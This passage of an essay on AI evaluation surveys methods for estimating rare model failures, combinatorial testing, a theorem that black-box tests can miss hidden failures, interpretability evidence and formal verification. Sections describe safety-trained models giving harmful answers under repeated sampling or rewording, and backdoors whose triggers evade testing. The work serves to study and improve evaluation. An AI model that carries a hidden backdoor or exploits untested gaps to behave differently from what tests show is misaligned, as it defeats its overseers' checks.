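1. Choose a test distribution *q* with a small divergence from every environment, draw the cases from it, and record the model's result on each.
2. For each environment, multiply every result by the weight pᵢ(z)/q(z), so that cases count for more if they are more common in the environment than in the test.
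3. Divide the weighted results into blocks of equal size and average each block.
4. Use the median of the block averages as the estimate for that environment.

The weights work because q(z) cancels. If ℓ(z) is the expected result on case *z*, the expected average of the weighted results is Σ_z q(z) × (pᵢ(z)/q(z)) × ℓ(z), which equals Σ_z pᵢ(z)ℓ(z), the failure rate in the environment. In the example, a failure counts double for customers who use that sum and not at all for everyone else.

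Taking the median guards against large weights, which can let a few cases dominate an average. The variance of a weighted result is at most 1 + V, so with 8(1 + V)/ε² tests in a block, the chance that the block's average misses by more than ε is at most one in eight. The median can miss by that much only if at least half of the block averages do, which becomes less likely as the number of blocks grows. The whole procedure takes of the order of (1 + V) log(m/δ)/ε² tests, where δ is the permitted chance that any of the *m* estimates misses.

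For the overlapping customers, 1 + V is at most 2, compared with 50 for the customers with nothing in common, so the formula gives at most 1/25 as many tests. Wu and colleagues also prove that the logarithm can't be avoided, using environments that each cover half of the cases. Even when the radius is at most 1, estimating all the failure rates takes at least on the order of log(m)/ε² tests.

They also prove that, under an overlap condition, an evaluator who draws independent cases from a fixed distribution *q* needs at least on the order of V/ε² tests. The condition is that, for some fixed constant *c*, no case is more than cS/ε times as likely in any environment as it is under *q*, where S is the largest value of 1 + χ²(pᵢ‖q) among the environments. A similar result holds for evaluators who adapt their tests as they go.

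Without the condition, a large radius may exaggerate the difficulty. Suppose an environment matches the test distribution except in one small region, which accounts for one in a thousand cases in the environment and one in a billion in the test. The divergence is then about 1,000. But the region can't change the failure rate by more than 0.1 percentage points, so an evaluator who wants an estimate accurate to within 1 percentage point can ignore it. Wu and colleagues leave open whether some version of the lower bound holds without the condition.

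The procedure can also cover infinitely many environments if a finite set comes close enough to all of them. For example, suppose each case is a row of *k* coin tosses and each possible bias of the coin defines an environment. The evaluator chooses a finite grid of biases so that every environment is within ε/2 of one on the grid in total variation distance, then runs the procedure on the grid. The number of tests grows roughly with √k, even though the number of possible rows doubles with every extra toss.

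The weights may be hard to obtain because they require the probability of each case in each environment. Nobody knows the probability that a hospital will send a particular request, word for word. The method is more practical if the environments differ only in how often they use a few categories of request, since the evaluator then needs only each category's share. The method estimates only averages. Wu and colleagues prove that black-box testing of claims about every case can fail badly even when the model is fairly simple.

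### Failures too rare to count

At a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, an evaluator needs about a million random tests to see ten failures. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) looked for ways to estimate such rates when random sampling isn't feasible. They compared two methods on small language models. One searches for inputs that produce the rare output, and the other extrapolates from numbers the model calculates before choosing a word. The search worked better, and both methods beat random sampling.

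A failure can also be rare for a single input, because a model's answers vary between attempts. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five open models with safety training. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, always choosing the most likely next word. When 10,000 answers to each request were randomly sampled, 74.0% of the requests got at least one harmful answer.

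Another model made these judgments, and Angell and colleagues acknowledge that it can make mistakes. With so many attempts, a judge that wrongly flagged just one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63% of requests, so some of the 74% may be false alarms.

To estimate the rates with fewer samples, they make an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its internal activations, which makes harmful answers more common. They sample from this version and weight each harmful answer by its probability in the original model divided by its probability in the unsafe one. This is the same reweighting as before, applied to answers instead of test cases. The estimate is right on average as long as the unsafe version can produce every answer that the original can.

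Angell and colleagues report that this method matches direct counting with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They checked it against direct counts from 10,000 samples per request, leaving out requests where the count was zero. A sample of that size has about a 37% chance of missing a failure that occurs at a rate of 1 in 10,000. The check therefore provides little evidence about the accuracy of much lower estimates, some as low as 5 in a trillion.

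In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) extrapolate from a model that fails often. Their main example is Qwen3-8B, an open model they trained to write secure code for comparing secret passwords or keys. It fails if it writes an ordinary comparison, whose running time can leak information about the secret. The model typically has no failures in 2,000 attempts, either before or after this training, so direct testing on that scale can't show whether the training helped.

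The method combines the word probabilities of the model before and after training:

log p_α = log p_before + α(log p_before − log p_after) − log Z

Here *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting α to −1 gives the trained model and setting it to 0 gives the original. Positive values go past the original and reverse the effect of the training, so failures become common. At α = 4.5, there were 124 failures in 1,024 attempts.

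The researchers then estimate how quickly the failure rate falls as α is reduced. For each failed answer, they calculate how fast the logarithm of its probability changes with α. The average over all the failures estimates the slope of the log failure rate, and they extend a straight line with this slope down to α = 0 and α = −1. They choose the starting point using a separate scan that doesn't require anyone to judge the answers.

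They compared 41 such estimates with direct counts, and 37 were within a factor of three. As a cross-check, they also reweighted the same failures in the way Angell and colleagues do. The two methods make different assumptions. Extrapolation needs the line to stay straight all the way to the target, while reweighting needs the amplified model to produce the same kinds of failure as the real one. Four of the estimates, all from the harder programming tasks, show what happens when an assumption fails:

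| Failure rate by direct count | Share of real failures also seen in the amplified model | Extrapolated rate, relative to the count | Reweighted rate, relative to the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.012% | 0% | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| 0.008% | 12% | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| 0.39% | 90% | 5.03 | 1.32 |
| 0.009% | 94% | 1.86 | 0.80 |

When the amplified model made different mistakes from the real one, reweighting could be wrong by a factor of more than 70. Extrapolation did better in those cases, but in one of them its estimate was still too low by a factor of eight. An auditor can't tell in advance whether the two models' mistakes will differ, because measuring what share of the real failures the amplified model reproduces requires the direct count that the method is meant to replace.

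All the estimates are for fixed prompts, short pieces of code and versions of one model. Every target had at least five failures in the direct count, so the method hasn't been checked on failure rates too low to count directly. The method also requires the word probabilities of both models, which outside evaluators of commercial systems usually don't have.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that avoids the mismatch between an altered model and the real one by sampling only from the original. As the model writes, the method uses the model's internal representations to shift the sampling budget towards partial answers that seem more likely to end in the failure, so it still requires access to the model's workings. The paper reports that the method is more efficient and reliable than direct sampling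 on safety-related tasks.

### From one prompt to many

A precise estimate for one prompt may be a poor guide to a slightly different one. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the model under test. Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, had an estimated harmful-answer rate of about one in a million on a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but 19% on the worst of that question's 25 rewrites.

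To predict the worst prompt in a large deployment, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate each test prompt's probability *p* of producing the harmful output, and extrapolate from the ten highest. They convert each probability into a score, ψ = −log(−log p). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that the highest scores often follow a simple pattern. If ψ(n) is the score that one prompt in *n* exceeds, then for large *n* and some constants *a* and *b*:

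log(1/n) = aψ(n) + b

Suppose one prompt in 100 has a probability of at least e⁻²⁰, or about 2 in a billion, of producing a given harmful output, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least e⁻¹⁰, or about 45 in a million. The exponent halves when the number of prompts grows tenfold. If this continues, the worst prompt in 10,000 will have a probability of about e⁻⁵, or 0.7%, and the worst in 100,000 will have about e^(−2.5), or 8%. A test of 1,000 prompts could therefore indicate a risk in a larger deployment even if the harmful output almost never appeared in the test.

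Jones and colleagues tested the method with requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, and 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large.

These tests mostly measured the probability of one exact sentence, because that is quick to calculate. In a smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled full answers and checked them for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. The average error was much lower, at 0.17 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 1.5).

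Angell and colleagues also forecast the worst prompt in a larger set, using their own estimates of each prompt's risk. They used 30% of their 7,725 rewrites to predict the worst cases among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. But they split the rewrites at random, so most of the original requests probably had rewrites in both parts. As with variants of a shared template, the result is better evidence about new wordings of familiar requests than about new requests.

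Average error also treats overestimates and underestimates as equally bad. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) argues for scores that can penalise them differently, since an underestimate may hide a real danger while an overestimate may waste an auditor's time. The forecasts by Jones and colleagues were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to the scores of all the test prompts.

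Both forecasting methods assume that deployment prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Jones and colleagues didn't study what happens when the distribution changes, and they point out that attackers may adapt their prompts to the model.

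## Why does case-by-case checking break down when inputs have many dimensions?

An evaluator can test a model on a million sums one by one, but the number of possible prompts for a language model is far larger. If a model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000^20, or 10^100, possible prompts of exactly 20 tokens. Testing them all at a billion prompts a second would take about 3 × 10^83 years, and many real prompts are thousands of tokens long.

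An evaluator can describe each case by a few features, such as its length, topic and language. Each feature is a dimension. If the evaluator divides each dimension into ten steps and tests one case in every cell of the resulting grid, *d* dimensions take 10^d tests, so three dimensions take 1,000 tests and ten take 10 billion. Coarser steps only delay the problem, since even with two steps per dimension, twenty dimensions give more than a million cells.

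This growth is called the curse of dimensionality. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, points out that it is a well-known problem in training machine-learning systems and also affects testing. General-purpose models make it worse because users can combine tasks freely. In his example, someone asks for the solution to an equation as a Latin poem. Testing equations, poems and Latin separately would not cover that combination.

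### What a test of a group leaves open

For a family this large, an evaluator who claims to have checked "every case" can only mean that they checked every group on some list. The list may be complete even though most cases in each group are untested.

In the addition example, suppose an evaluator divides each number's range into ten steps of 100 and tests one random pair from each of the resulting 100 cells. In the cell where both numbers are between 500 and 599, the hundreds column always carries, so the model that fails on triple carries gets a sum wrong whenever the units and tens columns also carry. This happens for 2,475 of the cell's 10,000 pairs, so a single random test has about a 75% chance of missing the failure.

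One passing case would show that the whole cell passes if all its members behaved alike, but whether they do is part of what the evaluator is trying to find out. Testing more members gives a better estimate of the cell's average, but it doesn't show whether each untested sum would pass.

### Covering every pair of values

Software testers have faced a similar problem for decades, because a program may have many settings that can affect one another. One method they use is combinatorial testing, in which the tester lists the factors that might matter and a few values for each, then covers every combination of values for any two or three factors rather than for all of them at once. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) notes that researchers have recently begun to use this method on large language models.

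Suppose an assistant's requests vary in three ways, with two values each. Testing every combination takes eight tests, but four are enough to cover every pair:

| Test | Language | Length | Search tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | English | Short | Off |
| 2 | English | Long | On |
| 3 | French | Short | On |
| 4 | French | Long | Off |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of their values. If the assistant fails on every long request in French, test 4 will reveal it, but if it fails on those requests only when the search tool is also on, it will pass all four tests.

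The savings grow quickly with the number of factors. Ten factors with four values each have 4^10, or 1,048,576, combinations. Any two of the factors have 16 combinations of values, and each test contains only one of them, so covering every pair takes at least 16 tests. With five factors, 16 tests are enough, but with ten they are not. A set of tests that covers all these combinations is called a covering array, and NIST, the US standards institute, explains that the smallest possible size is generally unknown. Colbourn, Kéri and colleagues (2010), in *Covering and radius-covering arrays*, give the best limits known at the time for ten four-valued factors:

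| Combinations covered | Tests needed, at least | Best known design |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair of values | 19 | 24 |
| Every three | 76 | 112 |
| Every four | 304 | 508 |
| Every five | 1,216 | 2,044 |
| Every six | 4,864 | 11,197 |
| All ten | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |

Running twenty-four tests instead of a million relies on an assumption about failures. *TestifAI* (2026), a paper on testing deep-learning systems, states it as most failures involving only a few interacting factors. If a failure needs five particular values at once, a design that covers every pair may easily miss it.

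### How well do pairs work on an AI model?

In *M³-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) tested AI models on every combination of their chosen changes to photographs and questions, so they could check what a smaller set of tests would have missed. They started with 1,500 questions about photographs. They altered each photograph in five ways, such as blurring it or changing its brightness, and each question in five ways, such as adding typing errors or swapping letters for similar-looking digits. Each kind of change came in four strengths, which gave 20 altered photographs and 20 altered questions per item, and 400 combinations of the two.

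They then tested whether items that pass every single-change test also pass when changes are combined. Two small open models, Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL, correctly answered 540 and 658 items, respectively, both in their original form and under each of the 40 single changes. Yet they got 28.7% and 25.8% of those items wrong under at least one combination. For example, Qwen2.5-VL correctly answered "Black" when either the photograph was slightly blurred or a few characters in the question were altered, but "Brown" when both changes were made.

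An average would have hidden this almost completely, since fewer than 0.6% of the combinations failed. The failures were spread over many items, and an affected item failed on average on only about seven of its 400 combinations.

Chance explains little of the result. When Wan and Wang reran the failures, about 90% failed again, while fewer than 1% of a matched set of passes failed. They reviewed 71 of the failures by hand and judged 57 to be genuine, so the true share of affected items may be somewhat lower than reported.

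The four factors in a pairwise design for this test are the kind and strength of the change to the photograph and the kind and strength of the change to the question. The design needs 25 tests per item because the five kinds of photograph change and five kinds of question change make 25 combinations. The table shows the share of affected items for which the tests found at least one failure, and compares the average for 64 such designs with other ways of choosing 25 combinations.

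| How the evaluator chooses 25 combinations | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 43% | 44% |
| To cover every pair of values | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest changes first | 65% | 68% |
| Combinations that most often caused failures in other models | 80% | 80% |

Covering every pair was only moderately better than choosing at random, and worse than starting with the strongest changes. Of the items that passed a pairwise design, roughly 16% for Qwen2.5-VL and 13% for Qwen3-VL would still have failed under some other combination.

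The results also provide a rough check on the assumption that few factors interact. If two values were enough to make an item fail, whatever the other two were, every pairwise design would find that failure. The least successful of the 64 designs found failures in 41% of affected items for Qwen2.5-VL and 47% for Qwen3-VL, so two values alone can explain a failure in at most about that share of affected items. In the rest, failure depended on at least three of the four values.

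Some of this may not be interaction in the usual sense. A label such as "typing errors, strength four" describes a huge number of possible questions, and Wan and Wang tested one for each item. The errors at strength four could be in different words from those at strength three, so a stronger change didn't include the weaker one. This helps explain why, among items that also passed all 25 combinations of maximum-strength changes, 14.1% for Qwen2.5-VL and 11.4% for Qwen3-VL failed elsewhere.

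What covering every pair guarantees also depends on how the evaluator defines the factors. If the altered photograph is one factor and the altered question is the other, covering every pair takes all 400 combinations. Splitting each change into two factors, kind and strength, reduces this to 25 combinations but gives a much weaker guarantee.

The study used four open models with 2.7 to 8 billion parameters, and the exact percentages probably differ for larger models. But a pairwise design leaves most combinations of all four values untested whatever the model's size, even if the model gets a perfect score.

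### A proof that testing can miss hidden failures

Wu and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of simple models, closing these gaps with black-box tests requires an enormous number of tests, no matter how they are chosen.

They study Boolean circuits, which are networks of basic logic gates. Each circuit takes *n* bits (zeros and ones) and outputs a single bit, so there are 2^n possible inputs. They count an output of 1 as a failure on that input and an output of 0 as a success. The evaluator can test any inputs, can use earlier results to choose the next one, and always learns whether the circuit failed. The task is to estimate the number of failing inputs to within a margin *M*.

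Let *T* be the number of tests. The theorem applies when:

T × (2M + 1) ≤ 2^(n−2)

Under this condition, no evaluator can get within the margin at least two-thirds of the time for every circuit in the class. The class contains all circuits up to a maximum size that only has to grow in proportion to *n*.

The proof sets the evaluator a guessing game:

1. Toss a fair coin. On heads, the model never fails. On tails, it fails on 2M + 1 inputs in a row, starting at a random place, and on no others.
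2. Suppose first that the evaluator follows a fixed rule for choosing tests. As long as every test passes, the rule always leads to the same *T* inputs.
3. The chance that the failing stretch includes any of these inputs is at most about T × (2M + 1)/2^n, which the condition limits to a quarter. So at least three times in four, the flawed model passes every test and looks identical to the perfect one.
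4. After a clean record, the evaluator has to give one estimate for both models. An estimate of *M* or less is too low by more than *M* if the model has 2M + 1 failures. An estimate above *M* is too high by more than *M* if the model has none.
5. An evaluator who gives the low estimate is therefore wrong at least 3/8 of the time (½ × ¾), and one who gives the high estimate is wrong at least half the time. Both rates are above one-third.

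Choosing tests at random doesn't help. A random strategy is a mixture of fixed rules, and each rule is wrong at least 3/8 of the time in this game, so the mixture is too. The random strategy must therefore be wrong at least that often on at least one circuit.

Finally, the proof must show that the flawed model belongs to the class. It does, because the model only has to compare the input, read as a number, with the start and end of the failing stretch. For 40-bit inputs, this takes on the order of a hundred logic gates. The flaw is therefore simple, even though it is hard to find by checking cases, and someone who could read the circuit might spot it immediately.

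With 40 bits, there are about 1.1 trillion inputs. If the evaluator wants the number of failures to within 10, the hidden stretch has 21 inputs, and the condition holds for up to 2^38/21, or about 13.09 billion, tests. Even after that many tests, an evaluator can't guarantee an estimate within 10 of the truth two-thirds of the time. (The theorem is stated for sufficiently large *n*, but the counting argument works at 40 bits.)

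The number of tests that isn't enough depends heavily on the margin:

| Margin on the number of failing inputs | Number of tests that can't guarantee it |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 275 billion |
| 10 | about 13.1 billion |
| 1,000 | about 137 million |
| 1,000,000 | about 137,000 |
| 1,000,000,000 | about 137 |

The top row shows that, for universal claims, even testing a quarter of all inputs can't reliably distinguish a perfect model from one with a single failure. In the bottom row, the margin is a billion inputs, about 0.09% of the total, and the theorem rules out almost nothing. This fits the earlier result that random samples work well for average claims. A model with 21 failures among 1.1 trillion inputs fails about once in 52 billion random cases, which makes little difference to any average.

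### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem is about guarantees that hold for every model in the class, including the worst. It gives no reason to think that a typical trained model has a hidden stretch of failures, and the coin toss in the proof isn't an estimate of how common such models are. An evaluator with good reason to rule out hidden stretches can draw a stronger conclusion from the same tests.

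As with Goodman's emeralds, more passes of the same kind can't supply those grounds. The grounds have to come from something that connects tested cases to untested ones, such as knowledge of how the model works or how its developer trained it. Wu and colleagues say that their negative results don't rule out positive guarantees about more restricted classes of functions, and they give one such class where a few random tests are enough.

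The theorem also doesn't directly cover language models. Wu and colleagues expect similar results for neural networks, including transformers, the type of network behind most language models, but they don't prove any. The extension is plausible, since a neural network can also compare two numbers. In practice, it matters more whether training ever produces such narrow failures, which a theorem about what is possible can't show.

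In other ways, the theorem makes the evaluator's job easier than it really is. It assumes that a model always gives the same output for the same input and that the evaluator never misjudges a result, but neither assumption holds for most real tests.

### Do real inputs fill the space?

Most of the 10^100 possible 20-token prompts are gibberish that nobody will ever type. Real inputs occupy a small, highly structured part of the space, so the counts at the start of this section may seem irrelevant. A defender of testing could add that users don't care about failures on random strings.

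Plausible prompts may be only a small part of all possible prompts, but there can still be far too many to test. If only ten tokens could plausibly come next at each point in a prompt, there would be 10^20 plausible prompts of 20 tokens. Testing them all at a million a second would take about three million years.

The theorem's counting argument also applies to a smaller space. If the realistic region contains *N* inputs, and the model could have a short run of failures anywhere in it, then N/4 replaces 2^(n−2) in the condition. Shrinking the region therefore reduces this number only in proportion to the region's size. For a test of a few thousand cases to be conclusive, the evaluator also needs a reason to rule out models with isolated failures.

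Case-by-case checking could still work if someone could show that a few features determine whether the model fails. Burden describes a maze by its width, its height, the layout of its walls and the position of the goal. If a system's success depended only on width and height, an evaluator could test a grid of sizes and ignore layout. But the evaluator would have to show that layout makes no difference, and that the system doesn't fail at some sizes and succeed again at larger ones. Burden also imagines a chess computer that beats the world champion but loses to an amateur. Someone who tested it only against strong players, assuming that weaker ones would be easier, would wrongly conclude that it could beat the amateur.

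Wan and Wang's results give some reason to doubt that realistic inputs are this orderly. People do send blurred photographs and mistyped questions. Two annotators checked 300 of the altered questions and judged that every one kept its meaning, but the models still gave different answers to some items that a person would regard as the same. Angell and colleagues' results on reworded harmful requests support the same doubt.

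The same study found a pattern in the failures. The combinations that most often caused failures in other models best predicted where a new model would fail, even on photographs that weren't used to choose those combinations. With ten tests per item, testing these combinations first found failures in about 70% of affected items for the Qwen models, compared with about 30% when Wan and Wang started with the strongest changes. This makes the search much more efficient, but it doesn't rule out further failures. After 25 tests, 7.5% of the accepted items for Qwen2.5-VL and 6.5% for Qwen3-VL still failed under some untested combination.

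The evaluator would also have to show that future inputs will stay in the realistic region. Users find new tasks for a model, other software feeds it text that no person would write, and attackers look for unusual inputs.

### Failures that someone has hidden

The structured-input reply is weakest when somebody has planted the failure. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a certain phrase. The model behaves normally on all other inputs, like the circuit with a hidden stretch of failures.

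If the trigger is one exact sequence of five tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10^25 possibilities. A random prompt of 20 tokens has 16 places where the sequence could start, so the chance that any of a billion such prompts contains it is less than 2 in 10^15. Testing realistic prompts may be no better, because an attacker can choose a phrase that ordinary users would never type.

Wu and colleagues describe their theorem as similar in spirit to work by Pichler and colleagues (2024) on the limits of backdoor detection, but note that the two deal with different objects and kinds of failure. The comparison weakens the most natural response to the theorem, which is that ordinary training rarely produces a narrow, isolated failure. That assumption may be reasonable, but it is much less safe if someone with access to the training process wants to produce such a failure.

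An evaluator might still find a failure by chance. The model may also react to phrases that resemble the trigger, so more inputs would cause failures. How many more depends on how the attacker trained the model, and an evaluator who sees only inputs and outputs cannot know the number in advance.

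## What other evidence can support a claim about untested cases?

The same tests can support a much stronger claim if the evaluator knows how a model's answers to different inputs are related. Parity functions are a simple example. A parity function takes a row of bits and outputs 1 if an odd number of the bits in a fixed selection of positions are 1. For 40 bits there are 2^40 parity functions, one for each possible selection.

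Any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs. Because they differ, one function counts a bit that the other ignores. Flipping that bit changes one function's output but not the other's, so it turns an agreement into a disagreement or the reverse. The inputs therefore fall into pairs, with one agreement and one disagreement in each.

Suppose an evaluator knows that a model computes some parity function but not whether it is the right one. If it is a wrong one, each random test has an even chance of exposing it, so the chance that 20 random tests all miss the error is 2^-20, or about one in a million. Twenty passes are then strong evidence that the model is correct on all 1.1 trillion inputs. If the evaluator doesn't know that the model computes a parity function, Wu and colleagues' theorem implies that even 275 billion passes can't guarantee this.

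This calculation assumes that the developer didn't train the model on the test questions. *Toward a Theory of Evaluability* (Talwar, 2026) drops that assumption. For a random set of 20 questions, about a million wrong parity functions give all the right answers (2^40 × 2^-20), so a model trained on those questions could easily have learned one of them. With 60 questions, the expected number of wrong functions that fit falls to about one millionth.

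It also isn't enough for the model to be close to a parity function. In Talwar's example, a model answers the test questions correctly but computes a wrong parity function everywhere else. It therefore matches a parity function on almost all inputs, yet it is wrong about half the time.

An evaluator can expose this model with a self-corrector, a technique that Blum and colleagues developed for testing programs. For each test question, the evaluator picks a random row of bits and makes a second row by flipping the question's bits wherever the random row has a 1. If the model computes a parity function, its answer to the original question is 1 when its answers to the two new rows differ and 0 when they match. The model is unlikely to have memorised either new row, so the combined answer comes from the function it computes on rows it hasn't memorised, and is wrong for about half of the test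 questions. The evaluator doesn't need an answer key for the new rows.

For addition, a similar assumption would be that the model works column by column and uses the same table for every column. The table would have 200 entries, because each of the 100 pairs of digits can come with or without a carry from the right. An evaluator could check every entry with 200 sums such as 3 + 8 and 39 + 81. If the model passed and the assumption held, the claim about all million sums would follow. But the model that fails on triple carries would also pass, because none of these sums has more than two carries. The inference fails for that model because it doesn't use the same table for every column.

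Talwar makes no assumption about the form of the model, because a developer may have built it on a large language model whose training outsiders can't inspect. An evaluator who makes such an assumption therefore needs separate evidence for it.

### Looking inside the model

Researchers can look for the procedure a model uses. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) did this for simple arithmetic in four language models, including Llama 3 8B, in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. They used activation patching, which involves running a model on one problem, such as 226 − 68, and replacing one component's activity with its activity on another problem, such as 21 + 17. If the original answer becomes less likely or the other answer becomes more likely, the component matters for the calculation.

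About 200 neurons in each of the middle and later layers, or 1.5% of the neurons there, were enough to produce most of the right answers. Most of these neurons responded to a rough pattern in the numbers, and they didn't carry out the column method that children learn. For example, one neuron was very active on subtractions with answers between 150 and 180, and made answers in that range more likely. Many such neurons each make 158 slightly more likely as the answer to 226 − 68, and their combined effect is enough to produce it. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

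If a model adds in this way, the 200-sum test can't justify a claim about a million sums. Two similar sums may depend on different neurons, so a right answer to one is weaker evidence about the other. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) describes behaviour that fits this account, such as models that added well in the usual notation but did badly with unfamiliar symbols, or gave different answers to A + B and B + A.

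Nikankin and colleagues located the neurons using only problems that the model got right, with numbers and answers up to 1,000. The only triple-carry sums in that range come to exactly 1,000, so the analysis would provide very little evidence about a model that fails on triple carries.

Later work hasn't settled how language models add. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) describes the evidence as divided between studies that found heuristics and others that found more orderly pathways, some of which handle separate digits.

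The most serious objection to this kind of evidence is that a mechanism found on tested inputs may not operate on others. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) describes an example from earlier research by Mamidanna and colleagues. A small set of a model's connections carried the numbers to where the model produces its answer, but this worked only for plain sums, not for word problems or computer code.

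The neurons that do the arithmetic seem to carry over better. Naganna and colleagues gave three Llama models the same calculations as symbols, word problems and Python code, and found a compact group of neurons that the models used for all three formats. When a model solved a problem in one format but not another, they copied these neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected most of the wrong answers, including more than 97% of those in addition and subtraction. But the failed runs show that a model can have the right neurons and still get the answer wrong, so finding a mechanism doesn't guarantee that it will work on the next input.

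### Two models that write database queries

Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr argue in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) that evaluators should check a model's mechanism as well as its answers. They trained two copies of a small model to turn English requests into SQL, a database query language. For example, "Pull up url from safekeeping copy" should become a query for the "website" column of the "backup" table. Every training example for one model included the schema, a list of the table and column names. The other model was trained without the schema and had to learn which names usually went with which words.

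Habibi and colleagues then made 100 pairs of prompts that differed in one word of the schema. A model passed the test for a pair if changing the word altered its preferred answer by a set amount, restoring the original activity in a single layer undid at least 90% of the change, and that layer also worked for most other pairs.

| Measure | Trained without the schema | Trained with the schema |
|---|---|---|
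| Table and column names correct | 93.5% | 99.1% |
| Whole query correct | 72.1% | 94.0% |
| Pairs passed in the mechanism test | 59% | 76% |
| Names correct when the schema is missing | 93.5% | 40.4% |

The models have similar accuracy only if we count correct names. When the whole query has to be right, they differ by 22 points, more than the 17-point gap in the mechanism test. The test in the last row separates them most clearly and needs no access to the models' internals. The model trained with the schema does much worse when the schema is missing, so it must have been using the schema.

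The model trained without the schema also passed 59% of the mechanism checks, so passing a check is weak evidence that a model uses the schema as intended. Habibi and colleagues say researchers still need to calibrate the thresholds on models with known mechanisms. They also limit their proposal to tasks with a well-defined intended method, which excludes much of what people ask language models to do.

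### When does a representation count as a cause?

*A Bounded Evaluation Protocol for Representational Systematicity* (Cao and Wang, 2026) sets stricter rules for this kind of evidence. Systematicity is the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts, as when someone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John". Cao and Wang trained T5, an older language model from Google, to turn sentences into formulas that represent who did what to whom. The model got every held-out sentence right, including passive sentences with a relative clause, a combination that never appeared in training.

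They then tested one explanation of this success, that the model keeps track of who fills each role and uses this information to write the formula. An explanation gets one of four verdicts:

- Unsupported: the tests don't find good evidence for the proposed representation.
- Present-only: researchers can read the information from the model's internal activity, but can't show that the model uses it.
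- Causal-use: changing the representation also changes the output, by more than matched control changes do.
- Undetermined: the evidence is incomplete or conflicting.

Under the rules, the role-based explanation qualified as causal use. To test the rules, Cao and Wang applied them to 41 cases where they already knew whether the representation was a cause. It was a cause in seven cases and not in the other 34. Treating any readable information as a cause produced 13 false positives, relying on interventions without the extra checks produced seven, and the full protocol produced one. The full protocol also recognised all seven true causes.

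This is better evidence about new combinations than right answers alone, because it connects the tested sentences to others that the model would handle with the same representation. But Cao and Wang tested only T5 models on artificial sentences, and their method can only test explanations that somebody has proposed.

Researchers also have to check an explanation on some set of inputs. In *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations*, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger proposes evaluating how well developers understand their models. He says that an explanation that is only accurate on average over a narrow set of inputs may be wrong in the worst cases, which leaves the evaluator in much the same position as with ordinary tests. An explanation is probably most useful when it predicts a failure on an untested input, because the evaluator can then test that input.

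### Proving a claim for every input

In formal verification, a computer program analyses a network's calculations and tries to prove that a property holds for every input in some region. For example, a toy network takes two numbers, *x* and *y*, each between 0 and 1. One unit computes x − y and another computes y − x, and each replaces a negative result with 0. The output is the sum of the two results. The property to prove is that the output never exceeds 1.5. There are infinitely many inputs, so nobody could test them all.

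A verifier can calculate with whole ranges instead of single numbers. Both x − y and y − x lie between −1 and 1, so each unit's result lies between 0 and 1, and the output lies between 0 and 2. This is true but too loose to prove the claim, because the calculation overlooks that the two results can't both be large. The verifier can tighten it by splitting the region:

1. If *x* is at least *y*, the second unit gives 0 and the output is x − y, which is at most 1.
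2. If *x* is less than *y*, the first unit gives 0 and the output is y − x, which is also at most 1.

These two cases cover every input, so the output never exceeds 1, which proves the claim. The proof needs no assumption about which inputs are likely, and it rules out failures between tested points.

The number of cases can double with every unit, so a network with 300 such units could have up to 2^300 cases, or about 2 × 10^90. Verifiers can rule out most cases without checking them, and researchers have proved useful properties of networks of about this size, including some designed to help aircraft avoid collisions. But no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. Transformers are harder still to verify, because they multiply quantities that all depend on the input, so the calculated ranges quickly become too wide to be useful. Early guarantees for transformers covered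 small models and slight changes to a word or two. A proof about every prompt a large language model might receive would be a far bigger task.

Someone also has to write the property as a formula. This is fairly easy for addition, but much harder for a question such as whether a cited passage supports a legal argument.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes basing the safety of AI systems on formal guarantees where possible. One of its examples is a rule that a system should never do anything that may plausibly harm a person. To check this rule, a verifier would need formal definitions of harm and causation, and a mathematical model of how the system's actions are likely to affect the world. If a definition leaves out a kind of harm, or the model leaves out a way an action can hurt somebody, the system can be dangerous even when the proof is valid.

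Dalrymple and colleagues accept that these parts are difficult to produce, and they would settle for a proven limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate of one, where a full proof isn't possible. They also point out that tests rest on strong assumptions. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a failure, its failure rate is probably low, but that may change if other drivers start to behave more aggressively around such cars. Someone who writes a proof at least has to state their assumptions about other drivers, so that readers can dispute them.

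### Searching where the claim is most likely to fail

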